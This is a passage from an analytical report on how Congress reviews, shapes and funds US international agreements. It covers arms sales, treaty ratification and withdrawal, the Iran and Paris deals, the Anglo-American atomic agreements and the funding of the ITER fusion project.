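The veto cannot be the whole reason Congress has never blocked a sale. When Congress began these reviews in 1974, it could block a sale with a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, but it blocked none in the nine years before *Chadha*. It came closest in 1981, when opponents of the Saudi radar planes fell three votes short of a Senate majority. Before the vote, Reagan had given senators written commitments about the sale, and in 1985 Congress passed a law requiring the president to certify, before delivery, that these commitments had been met.

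In February 1986 Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and the change soon made a clear difference. By May, large majorities in both chambers had voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia, which would have ended the sale under the old rule. Reagan vetoed the resolution and on the same day promised the Senate majority leader, Robert Dole, that he would leave out the Stinger missiles. Two weeks later 34 senators voted to sustain the veto, the minimum he needed. The concession probably saved the sale of the other 1,800 missiles, because 73 senators had first voted against the package, more than enough to override him.

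Of the 102 joint resolutions, only the 1985 Jordan resolution became law. Like that year's law on nuclear cooperation with China, it postponed the deal but did not forbid it.

All five cases involved countries the United States wanted to arm. A president who proposed sharing military technology with a main rival would probably lose more senators from his own party, but we cannot estimate how many from the votes on Saudi Arabia and Pakistan.

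### Why counting votes can mislead

Suppose an administration wants to make ten arms sales and learns privately that the committees will resist four of them. It abandons one, removes a weapon from two others and successfully vetoes the resolution against the fourth. The public record then shows nine proposed sales and no defeats, although Congress changed three of the ten. An administration that ignored the committees and vetoed every resolution would have almost the same record, with ten proposed sales and no defeats, even though Congress had no influence over it.

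Researchers call this a selection problem, because the deals that reach a vote are not a fair sample of the deals that presidents wanted. Solving it would require knowing what each president would have proposed if Congress had no say, which is seldom public. The Congressional Research Service says that opposition in Congress has affected the timing and contents of some sales and "may have" dissuaded presidents from proposing others. The second effect is hard to confirm because those sales never became public.

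A sale can fail even when Congress does not vote to block it, as happened with F-16s for Pakistan. An attempt to force a vote on a resolution against the sale failed in March 2016. But members objected to paying for the planes with American military aid, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan did not accept the offer by the deadline in late May. A list of successful resolutions would omit both this case and George W. Bush's withdrawal of the Russian nuclear agreement in 2008.

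Congress can also get too much credit, since a president may drop a deal for his own reasons, as Bush may have done. The evidence of congressional influence is strongest when a president makes his first proposal public and then gives something up, as Reagan did with the Stingers.

The Senate's few treaty rejections also understate how many treaties it would have rejected, because presidents normally avoid votes they expect to lose. The Senate never voted on Jimmy Carter's SALT II treaty, and it voted on the test ban treaty, which it rejected, only because Bill Clinton lost control of the schedule.

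### Declaring an emergency

The president can skip the waiting period in the arms sales review by stating that an emergency requires an immediate sale in the interests of national security. He must send Congress a detailed justification but does not need its agreement.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo used this emergency power in May 2019 for 22 pending transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, including an agreement to make parts for guided bombs in Saudi Arabia. Shared manufacturing takes time to set up, so it is hard to see why that agreement could not wait another 30 days. Earlier administrations had used the power for Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia. Under Joe Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken declared five such emergencies for sales to Ukraine and Israel.

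Marco Rubio has used the power more often. He declared an emergency in February 2025 to sell bombs and bulldozers to Israel, and did so again in March 2026 for sales to Israel, the UAE and Jordan. Legis1 (2026), a site that reports on Congress, lists further cases in May 2026 for Israel, the UAE, Kuwait and Qatar, and argues that the administration now uses the waiver routinely. That is a fair description of the pace, but the US war with Iran, which began at the end of February 2026, gave Rubio a better claim to an emergency that year than Pompeo had in 2019.

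Presidents have repeatedly used waivers to avoid the review, which suggests that it is a burden to them, at least because of the time it takes. But waivers also weaken the committees' influence during the private stage, because a member who places a hold knows that the administration can go around it.

Congress can pass a law to stop a sale at any time before delivery. This becomes harder once a foreign government has signed the contract, because cancelling it would certainly annoy that government and might leave the United States owing it money. INARA has no emergency waiver that the administration could have used in 2026.

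### Can a difficult Senate help a negotiator?

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game". A negotiator bargains with a foreign government at one level and with people at home, such as legislators, at the other. Putnam called the agreements that would win approval at home a government's "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

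Suppose a treaty would require a rival to scrap some of its missiles. The president would accept 100, but the Senate insists on at least 200. If the rival is willing to scrap up to 250, the president can truthfully say that the Senate would reject 150, and he may get 200 or more. If the rival will not go above 180, there is no deal, even though the president and the rival would both have accepted 150. Political scientists call the first effect, in which limits at home help a negotiator get better terms, the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued for it.

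There is some evidence for both outcomes. The Senate won written Soviet assurances on inspections by holding up the INF Treaty. But in the test ban talks, American negotiators could not get the looser terms that might have satisfied more senators. A strict legislature helps a negotiator only if the other side wants the deal enough to make concessions and believes what he tells them about the votes at home.

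Lisa Martin, another political scientist, argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures also make promises more believable. A government that leaves its legislature out may not get the laws or money it needs to keep its word, and foreign governments know this. If legislators are involved from the start, their support gives the other side good reason to expect the promise to last. On this view, avoiding Congress makes an agreement easier for a president to reach but also less valuable.

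The 2015 Iran deal fits the argument fairly well, since Congress never approved it and the next president abandoned it. INARA gave Congress a role but did little for the deal's credibility, because 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against it. When an agreement survives a disapproval rule, foreign governments learn only that its opponents lacked two-thirds of Congress. They learn much more from an approval vote, such as the Senate's 86 to 13 vote in 2008 for nuclear cooperation with India. But Reagan kept to the SALT II limits for years although the Senate had never approved the treaty, so a promise can last without a vote when both sides still find it useful.

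### The price of a dove's treaty

Presidents Reagan, Clinton and Obama made concessions to win approval for arms treaties, but some presidents have had to concede more than others. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz tried to explain why in *The Ratification Premium*, using a mathematical model of treaty approval that they compared with four treaties between Washington and Moscow.

The model begins with what a politician wants from military spending:

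U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military and f is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second part is the country's share of an international prize, which depends on its military effort relative to the rival's. The number g measures how much the politician cares about that prize, so hawks have a higher g than doves.

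Suppose the rival spends 4% and the United States spends 10%. A hawk with g = 1 would like to spend 16%, and a dove with g = 0.25 would like to spend 6%, so the dove would cut spending even if the rival did nothing in return. Senators know less than the president about whether the rival will keep its side of a treaty. If a hawk proposes cuts, they can infer that he trusts the rival to comply. If a dove proposes the same cuts, they learn much less, because he might want them anyway.

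A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject well (the "endorser" in the model). Such a senator usually wants something in return, most often more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues show that the endorsement is still informative even when everyone knows the president made concessions to get it. The endorser knows whether the rival is likely to comply and would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty, so other senators can judge the danger from the size of the concessions. The additional concessions a dove must make are the "ratification premium".

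The four cases match this account. Richard Nixon had to satisfy his military chiefs over the first SALT agreements in 1972, but he gave them weapons programmes that Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway". Jimmy Carter had to offer much more for SALT II. After failing to win over two other senators, his staff turned to Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat and defence expert, who wanted military spending to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3%, and on 12 December 1979 he announced an increase of about 4%. Nunn was still not satisfied, and two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a history of the treaty debate, thought the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in August 1979.

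The other two cases are closer together. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads, relied on inspections under an older treaty and passed 95–0. Obama's New START set the limit at 1,550. He promised most of the $85 billion for the weapons complex when he submitted the treaty, and the rest, over $4 billion, only after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections. His officials contacted Jon Kyl at least 30 times in 15 months. When Kyl withdrew his support, they kept the same offer open and won the endorsement of another Republican, Bob Corker, who negotiated INARA five years later.

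Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements since 1945, nine signed by Republican presidents and six by Democrats. All nine Republican agreements won approval, and no more than six senators voted against any of them. Four of the six Democratic agreements won approval, but the difference in success rates is not statistically significant. The difference in opposition is more striking. Democrats have usually voted for Republican presidents' treaties, while only 7% of voting Republicans supported the test ban and 32% supported New START.

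This pattern rests on only four cases and could have other causes. Relations with Moscow were worse when Carter and Obama asked for votes than when Nixon and Bush did. New START also had a new inspection system for senators to examine. Kreps and colleagues point out that hawkishness and party loyalty have the same effect in their model, so a Republican who fears the rival country and one who wants to deny a Democrat a victory will vote the same way and demand similar concessions.

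Their evidence also bears on Putnam's argument. Senators cannot commit to stop asking for more once a treaty is signed, so a president who wins concessions from a rival may still have to make concessions to senators. The model, though, assumes that the rival's concession is fixed and that the rival does not react to what the president promises senators. Moscow apparently raised no objection to the extra spending of 1979 or 2010.

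These arms control treaties are the only cases here that involve a main rival, but they limited weapons rather than shared technology. A president could reassure hawks by spending more on weapons the treaty did not cover. Sharing technology would give the rival new abilities, and more American spending might not make up for that. A rival in a joint project might also object to military spending aimed at it in a way the Soviet Union did not.

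### How voters judge an olive branch

A president's reputation may also affect how the public reacts. Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested this in April and May 2017 with a survey experiment on a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary president in 2027 and tense relations with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the participants then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and the other half read that he had left things as they were.

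The conciliatory policy raised disapproval of both kinds of president, by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. The participants then read how China had responded. If China took advantage of the gesture, they punished both presidents, and the dove more. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval but the dove still lost some. People were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest, and they saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate. The peer-reviewed version, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019), also concludes that hawks are better placed at home to begin a reconciliation.

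The result is useful because the imaginary rival was China, and a gap of 23 points is large. But the president in the story acted alone and could reverse his decision by sending the troops back. Participants were not asked whether he should hand over valuable technology, and they heard no senators calling a deal dangerous. The study also measured approval of the president, which affects senators' votes only indirectly. In a December 2010 poll, 83% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about New START, so most senators could decide without much pressure from voters.

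### Going around the Senate

A president who wants to avoid the ratification premium can choose a kind of agreement that needs no two-thirds vote. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to do this more often, chiefly through executive agreements, as the parties move further apart, because winning a hawkish endorsement will take larger concessions.

Glen Krutz and Jeffrey Peake gave a less partisan explanation for the rise of executive agreements in a 2009 book. They argued that the treaty process was too slow for the number of agreements the United States had come to make, and that Congress accepted the change and often authorised it. In its recent reports, the State Department cites statutes more often than any other authority, which partly supports their argument. But most of these agreements are routine, and efficiency explains much less about the few that a third of the Senate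 would oppose, such as the Iran deal. Congress can respond by making its review apply to every form of agreement, as it did in INARA, though only for Iran's nuclear programme.

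## How long do executive agreements last?

A president who bypasses the Senate gets an agreement sooner, but the other government will want to know whether it will outlast him. The American record is mixed, as shown by two agreements with Iran that Congress had not approved. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal less than three years after negotiators finished it. The agreement that Jimmy Carter's officials reached in January 1981 to free the American hostages in Tehran created a claims tribunal in The Hague that was still working more than forty years later.

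### Who can end an agreement

A president can withdraw from an agreement, and many agreements let a government leave lawfully after giving notice, often of six months or a year. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos found withdrawal clauses in 70% of a random sample from the United Nations' treaty collection, according to *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko, 2019). Leaving a non-binding commitment usually requires no notice.

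Congress can override an older treaty or executive agreement inside the United States by passing a new law, because when a statute and a treaty conflict, American courts apply the later one. In 1798 Congress declared the country's treaties with France void. But the United States normally remains bound to the other government until the president withdraws from the agreement, and Congress may not be able to make him do so. In 1920 it directed Woodrow Wilson to give notice ending parts of several commercial treaties. He refused, saying that Congress had no such power.

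An agreement can also fail while it remains in force if nobody carries it out. Some treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice because Congress had passed no such law, even though the United States had a duty under international law to obey the judgment. Texas later executed the prisoner.

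| Form | Can a later president end it alone? | What can Congress do? |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | In practice yes, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on it | Override it at home by statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Probably the international promise, but not the statute behind it | Repeal or change the statute |
| Sole executive agreement | Yes | Override it at home by statute |
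| Non-binding commitment | Yes, at once | Forbid the actions needed to carry it out |

### Goldwater v. Carter

The Constitution explains how the United States makes a treaty but not how it leaves one. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in 1979. In December 1978, after deciding to recognise the communist government in Beijing, President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate had approved in 1955 by 64 votes to 6. He used a clause that allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled that Carter needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority in both chambers, but an appeals court reversed the ruling.

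On 13 December 1979, less than three weeks before the treaty was due to end, the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case. The justices disagreed on why, according to the opinions published by FindLaw. William Rehnquist, writing for four of the nine, thought the dispute was a political question that no court should decide. He noted that the Constitution contained no procedure for ending treaties and that different treaties might need different procedures. Lewis Powell replied that this reasoning would stop courts from acting even if a president put a defence treaty into effect after the Senate had rejected it. He wanted to dismiss the case only because Congress had not yet opposed Carter. The Senate had debated a resolution claiming a say in ending defence treaties but had never taken a final vote.

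Only William Brennan would have ruled for the president, and on a narrow ground. He reasoned that ending the treaty followed from the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign governments, because the treaty was based on the premise that Taiwan's government was the government of China. This reasoning would not cover a president leaving an arms control treaty with a government he still recognised. Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted to hear full argument, and Thurgood Marshall agreed with the dismissal without giving reasons.

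Presidents have benefited from *Goldwater*, although it was not decided in their favour. When 32 members of the House sued George W. Bush in 2002 for leaving the missile defence treaty with Russia, a federal judge relied on the case to dismiss the suit. Howard Wachtel writes that there is still almost no controlling precedent on whether a president may end a treaty alone. In 1979 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the idea that presidents have a general power to do so, but a report prepared for the committee in 2001 conceded that they could exercise it in practice.

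### Why the Senate's consent has not kept presidents in

The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush left it in June 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. The Senate also approved the INF Treaty almost unanimously, and Donald Trump left it in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned. In November 2020 he left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In January 2026 he directed officials to withdraw the United States from the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. That withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice.

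In each case the Senate had given the president permission to join without attaching a condition about leaving, though it could have attached one. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars who summarise the law, said in 1987 that such a condition would presumably bind a president who then ratified the treaty. Senators have seldom asked for one, perhaps because supporters of a treaty are usually thinking about getting it approved, and the president who submits it has no plans to leave.

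Once a president has given notice of withdrawal, opponents in Congress need enough votes to override a veto to stop it, as they do with an arms sale. Some members of Congress tried to condemn the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in a non-binding resolution, but it did not pass.

Before the United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty, Congress passed a law in December 2019 requiring the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving the other members formal notice of withdrawal. The administration gave that formal notice in May 2020 without waiting. The Justice Department later defended this in a legal opinion, arguing that the waiting period interfered with the president's exclusive power to carry out and end treaties. No court ruled on the argument, and Joe Biden decided in 2021 not to rejoin.

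Still, the ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, through the terms of six presidents before George W. Bush, and the INF Treaty lasted 31. Withdrawing had been just as easy throughout that time, but presidents stayed because they thought the limits on Moscow justified accepting limits on the United States.

### The law against leaving NATO

Trump's criticism of NATO in his first term prompted senators to try to prevent a withdrawal. The North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave on one year's notice. In December 2023 Congress added a provision to the annual defence law that forbids the president to suspend or leave the treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present approve or Congress passes an act. It also bars him from spending money on a withdrawal. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored it with Marco Rubio, who was then a senator.

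Jack Goldsmith and the law professor Curtis Bradley considered an earlier bill of this kind in 2019. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) notes that they thought a president could leave a treaty when Congress was silent, but that his authority would be "much less certain" if Congress forbade it. They also expected such a law to make courts more willing to decide the question. The law answers Powell's 1979 objection because Congress has now taken a position. In Jackson's terms, the power of a president who defied it would be at its lowest ebb, and he would win only if the power to leave treaties belonged to him alone.

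The Justice Department's opinion on Open Skies shows that the executive branch would probably claim that. A president could also challenge the law's first route under *Chadha*, because a vote of the Senate alone is not legislation, though supporters could reply that the Treaty Clause gives the Senate a special role. The second route, an act of Congress, avoids this problem. Someone would still need standing to sue.

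The law cannot make a president defend an ally. He could bring troops home, leave posts in the alliance empty or announce that he would not fight, without giving notice of withdrawal. A statute against leaving therefore protects legal membership much better than it protects the promise to defend allies, which makes membership valuable.

### Do treaties last longer than executive agreements?

Julian Nyarko, then a researcher at Columbia Law School, studied how long agreements last using *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's yearly list of American agreements. He tracked agreements concluded from 1982, when an index he needed to trace them first appeared, until 2012. He counted an agreement as ended in the year it dropped off the list. An earlier draft by Nyarko gives the total as 7,966 agreements.

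He used survival analysis, statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. A simple average of how long agreements lasted would mislead, because many were still in force in 2012 and their final length was unknown. Survival analysis estimates the risk that an agreement still in force will end in a given year, so it can include agreements that had not yet ended. Small differences in the yearly risk add up. If 3% of the remaining executive agreements ended each year but only 1% of the remaining treaties did, 54% of the executive agreements and 82% of the treaties would still be in force after 20 years.

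Nyarko found that treaties were significantly less likely to drop off the list in any year. The difference remained after he allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed the agreement and how divided Congress was. He also tried to separate the few executive agreements that Congress approved after negotiation from the many that rested on older statutes, by searching for agreements made in the two years before each approving law.

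He also explained the difference in his earlier draft. A president must spend time and make concessions to win two-thirds of the Senate, so choosing that route shows foreign governments that he is serious. He is more cautious about causation in the published article.

In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objected that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long the governments meant the agreement to last. According to Koremenos, most international agreements have a fixed term, and many have successors. The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four agreements on surplus American farm goods by 1967. All four included cotton, but the other goods and the total value changed with the market. In data like Nyarko's, such a series would count as several endings, though the two governments had cooperated throughout.

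She tested the idea on her own random sample of 234 agreements, 76 of which included the United States. The American executive agreements had fixed terms far more often than the treaties did, and they were far more likely to deal with matters whose future was hard to predict. She also noted that a treaty may last forever because it requires very little, which she thought was true of many human rights treaties that the United States has joined.

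The science agreement between the United States and China illustrates her point. Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, and their governments renewed it about every five years, including in 2018, during Trump's first term. In 2023 and 2024 they extended it for only months at a time while arguing over its terms. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years but limited it to basic research. The expiry dates gave American officials regular chances to narrow the agreement without leaving it.

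Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, also noted that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. The other side may have withdrawn, or the two governments may have replaced it with something better, and neither would show that the United States was unreliable. The list also includes "zombie pacts", unused agreements that nobody has ended. He doubted the theory about seriousness too, because other governments usually commit themselves before they know which route a president will take. The standard examples, SALT II and the Moscow Treaty of 2002, did not persuade him because American senators had insisted on the treaty form, while Moscow's demands concerned other matters.

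Both criticisms are strong. Nyarko showed that agreements in treaty form last longer, but not that a president could make a particular agreement last longer by sending it to the Senate. Swaine suggests that treaties may last longer because senators and presidents tend to use them for matters with large, lasting stakes.

### The case for agreements backed by a statute

Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor, argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that the United States should make nearly all its important agreements by statute. She thought scholars who saw treaties as the firmer commitment had paid too much attention to the Senate's two-thirds vote and too little to what happens afterwards.

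Hathaway's first reason was that a treaty may need a separate law before courts will enforce it. A president can win 67 senators and still lack the House majority he needs to carry out the treaty. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress can approve the agreement and change American law in a single act. Her second reason concerned withdrawal. A president who leaves a congressional-executive agreement ends the promise to the other government, but he cannot repeal a statute. If the statute requires the government to act whether or not the agreement is in force, he must keep complying until Congress changes the law. The statute can also bar him from leaving unless a new law approves it, though Hathaway thought that *Chadha* probably prevented Congress from reserving the decision to a vote that bypasses the president.

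The North American Free Trade Agreement gives her some support. Trump threatened to leave it in 2017 and 2018, and its text allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. Lawyers disagreed about whether the tariff cuts in the 1993 statute would survive withdrawal. The United States stayed in until July 2020, when a replacement that Congress had also approved by statute took effect. Business opposition probably influenced Trump at least as much as the legal uncertainty.

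Critics raise two objections. First, Bradley disputes the claim that presidents can leave treaties more easily than congressional-executive agreements, and Jean Galbraith, another law professor, points out that a withdrawal clause gives the next president an easy exit from either. Second, the durable kind of agreement Hathaway describes is uncommon. Swaine notes that Hathaway compared treaties needing further legislation with agreements that Congress approved after negotiation, and her own search found only a few of the latter. Most executive agreements backed by a statute rest on a general permission that Congress gave years earlier. There may be no current member of Congress who voted for that permission, and American law does not change when the president withdraws from the agreement.

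Hathaway and Nyarko therefore disagree less than they seem to. The executive agreements Nyarko studied are mostly routine ones made under old permissions, and Hathaway's argument is strongest for the rare ones that Congress has examined and written into law. Her argument is more useful to a president planning one large agreement, because he can choose what to ask Congress to put in the statute.

### Iran: relief that had to be renewed

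The JCPOA had no withdrawal clause, and as a non-binding commitment it did not need one. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving. The deal had a procedure for complaints about cheating, but he did not use it. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected to the terms themselves, which he considered far too generous.

Trump could leave the Iran deal easily because Obama had eased sanctions without Congress repealing them. The statutory waivers lasted only 120 or 180 days, so a president who wanted to stay in the deal had to keep renewing them. Trump renewed them in January 2018 and said it would be the last time. In May he brought the sanctions back without a vote in Congress, giving companies 90 or 180 days to end their business with Iran. If Congress had repealed the sanctions, Trump would have had to ask it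 to pass them again or impose new ones under his emergency powers.

Britain, France and Germany opposed the withdrawal and tried to keep trade with Iran alive through a special payment channel, but it completed only one known transaction. Large companies preferred the American market to the Iranian one. Iran kept to the nuclear limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

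Biden tried to revive the deal. Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and American officials said they could not give one. The talks failed for this and other reasons. The earlier US withdrawal had shown how easily a president could leave, which made it harder for the next president to get an agreement with Iran. The UN sanctions returned in September 2025 after the three European governments accused Iran of violating the deal.

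### The Paris Agreement: in, out, in and out

The 2015 Paris Agreement requires each member to set its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and report on its progress, but does not legally require members to meet their targets. Obama joined in September 2016 without asking Congress. His lawyers relied partly on the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had already approved.

Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement barred any member from giving notice until three years after it entered into force, and the notice then took another year, so the United States could not leave until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and US membership resumed on 19 February 2021, after a gap of 107 days. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left a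 second time on 27 January 2026.

The waiting period kept American delegates at the climate talks for most of Trump's first term and left the agreement intact for Biden, but it did not preserve the policy behind US membership. The United States was a member for almost nine years, and for nearly half of that time its government had announced that it was leaving. A researcher who counted only years in force, as Nyarko did for earlier agreements, would miss this.

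By comparison, Congress passed the clean energy subsidies as a law in 2022. Trump could slow them down by administrative means, but he needed a new law to cut them, which a Republican Congress passed in July 2025. Even so, neither the subsidies nor the membership outlasted a change in the party in power.

Leaving the 1992 convention could make it harder to return to the Paris Agreement, because only the convention's members may join the agreement. Some legal scholars argue that a later president could rejoin the convention based on the Senate's original consent. Others might insist on a new two-thirds vote.

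### Britain and the bomb, 1943 to 1958

The wartime atomic agreements with Britain are the closest American example of a pact to jointly build the most dangerous technology of its day. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the first at Quebec in August 1943. They agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without each other's consent. British scientists joined the American project. The second agreement, a short memorandum signed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944, promised full military and commercial cooperation after the war until both governments agreed to stop.

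Roosevelt did not tell Congress about either. The project was secret, and he relied on his own authority as commander in chief. He died in April 1945. When the British cited the Hyde Park memorandum that summer, American officials could not find their copy, and the British had to supply one. Somebody had filed the American copy with the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because the title used the bomb's code name, "tube alloys", which sounded like something for ships.

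Harry Truman promised Britain in November 1945 that atomic cooperation would continue. But Congress was drafting a law to put atomic energy under civilian control, and members wanted to keep atomic secrets from other countries. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 barred the government from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country, including Britain. Truman signed the Act although he knew of the wartime promises. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that he would have written it differently if he had known of the Quebec Agreement.

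Leading senators were alarmed to learn in 1947 that the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and accepted a larger American share of uranium from the Belgian Congo, in return for a limited exchange of information. Britain had already decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one in October 1952.

Congress relaxed the law in 1954 so that the United States could share some military information with allies. It made a larger change in July 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb the same year. The United States could now share weapon design information with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, a condition that only Britain then met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the day after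 the change, and it took effect a month later.

That agreement is still in force. The governments exchange warhead designs and test data, and the United States has supplied reactor technology for submarines and, under a 1959 amendment, nuclear material and parts. A separate 1963 agreement let Britain buy American submarine missiles, which it now draws from a stock shared with the US Navy. The two governments had to renew the part of the older agreement covering transfers of material about every ten years, and each renewal went to Congress for review, until they removed the expiry date in 2024.

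The wartime and later agreements had the same two partners and covered much the same subject. The main legal difference was that the 1958 agreement rested on a law permitting the sharing, while the wartime ones depended on a president who had died and a promise that most of the government did not know about. Interests had also changed. In 1946 many Americans thought they had a nuclear monopoly worth protecting. By 1958 the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb, and Britain had its own weapon designs to offer.

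### What the lasting agreements have in common

A statute does most to make an agreement last when it makes cooperation the default. The 1958 law lets officials keep exchanging information with Britain unless someone acts to stop them, whereas under the JCPOA, sanctions on Iran would return unless the president kept signing waivers. Congress had provided the legal authority in both cases, but it lifted the ban on sharing with Britain and left the Iran sanctions in place. A president who wants to bind his successors therefore needs a statute that changes the default, which is harder to get than a waiver because a majority in Congress must vote for it.

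Money can also help an agreement last without a vote in Congress. The 1981 settlement with Iran placed $1 billion of Iranian funds in an account to pay American claimants and moved their lawsuits from American courts to a tribunal. A president who abandoned it would have faced angry American companies and reopened lawsuits. The two countries kept paying claims even though they had no diplomatic relations. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, imposed no financial loss or other penalty on a government that left.

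Routine use also helps executive agreements last. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to keep their warships and aircraft from colliding or provoking one another at sea. Congress did not vote on the agreement, and it has outlasted the Soviet Union. Officers use the signals in it, and for decades the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. The navies had their own reasons to keep it going, whoever was president. Neither side had to give up anything valuable, though, so the agreement is a weak guide to how a more ambitious deal would fare.

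These cases are too few and too different to show which feature matters most. National interests alone explain some of them. The ABM Treaty had an easy exit and no money tied to it, yet it lasted for 30 years, until a president wanted missile defences more than the treaty. Britain, which has had its arrangement since 1958, offered useful designs and had no quarrel with the United States. No rival of the United States has had a similar arrangement.

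Agreements to share technology are also harder to reverse than agreements to limit weapons or lift sanctions. Trump could restore the sanctions on Iran, and the United States could begin building the missiles that the INF Treaty had banned. The 1946 act stopped the flow of new information to Britain, but Congress could not take back what British scientists had learned while helping to design the bomb at the Los Alamos laboratory. Several of them worked on the bomb that Britain tested six years later.

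## Can Congress stop a joint technology project by withholding money?

An agreement can fail even after it takes effect if Congress refuses to fund it. The Senate votes on a treaty once, but a joint project that depends on federal money needs Congress to approve funding every year, often for decades.

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation act sets up or continues the programme and may name a sum for it. An appropriation act then supplies the money, usually for a single fiscal year starting on 1 October. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, and the amount appropriated can be much smaller than the amount authorised. For 2024, according to Counsel Stack's *Fusion energy sciences program*, the law authorised about $419 million for building ITER, an international fusion reactor, but Congress appropriated about $240 million. Congress can also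 attach conditions to the money. Its spending law for 2026 barred officials from using the funds to implement the Arms Trade Treaty until the Senate approves it.

A president's veto can protect a deal under a disapproval law, but it does little to help a project that needs appropriations. The president can reject a spending bill but cannot add money to it. If 218 representatives refuse to fund a joint project, it gets no money that year, even if all 100 senators support it.

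### ITER

ITER is an international reactor project meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can release far more energy than it takes to heat them. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea at their 1985 summit in Geneva, and the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Europe and Japan designed the reactor together. The first design would have cost about $10 billion. Congress stopped the American funding, and the United States left in 1998 because of the project's predicted cost and management, according to AIP, the policy news service of the American Institute of Physics. The other partners carried on and cut the cost roughly in half. In January 2003 George W. Bush announced that the United States would return, and China joined the talks that year.

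This time Congress wanted to settle the funding first. Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, won a House vote to delay any American commitment until March 2006. AIP quoted him as wanting agreement on "how we're going to pay for ITER before we sign on the dotted line". The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 then let the energy secretary negotiate an agreement, but barred spending on construction until 120 days after Congress received the text. The secretary also had to report on the project's management and explain how the United States would pay without cutting other research in the department's science office.

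Negotiators from the seven members (the European Union, Japan, China, India, South Korea, Russia and the United States) initialled the agreement on 24 May 2006. In September Boehlert wrote that it met the act's requirements, and the members signed it in November. By then Congress had authorised American participation and reviewed the text, which is more than it did for most of the agreements in the previous section.

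A year later, Bush made the first large funding request, $160 million for the American contribution in 2008. A House committee supported the full amount in the summer of 2007, but the money was cut during year-end budget talks between Congress and the White House. The report on the final law provided "$0 for the U.S. contribution to ITER" and about $10.7 million for related research, or 7% of the request, according to AIP (2008). It also directed the Energy Department not to make up the difference from other fusion money. Bush signed the law because a veto would also have blocked the budgets of most of the government.

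Congress still supported fusion, and gave domestic research about $10 million more than Bush had requested. It was protecting American laboratories from the cost of construction abroad, which was also the purpose of the reporting rule in the 2005 act.

At a hearing in April 2008, Senator Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, warned that the cut might leave the United States owing $750 million under the agreement's default clause. His state had an interest in the outcome because its Oak Ridge National Laboratory managed the American share of the work. The Energy Department assured ITER's director that the United States would meet its obligations, and the American team kept going with minimal staff. Congress provided $124 million for 2009, according to *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009), though the administration had asked for $214.5 million.

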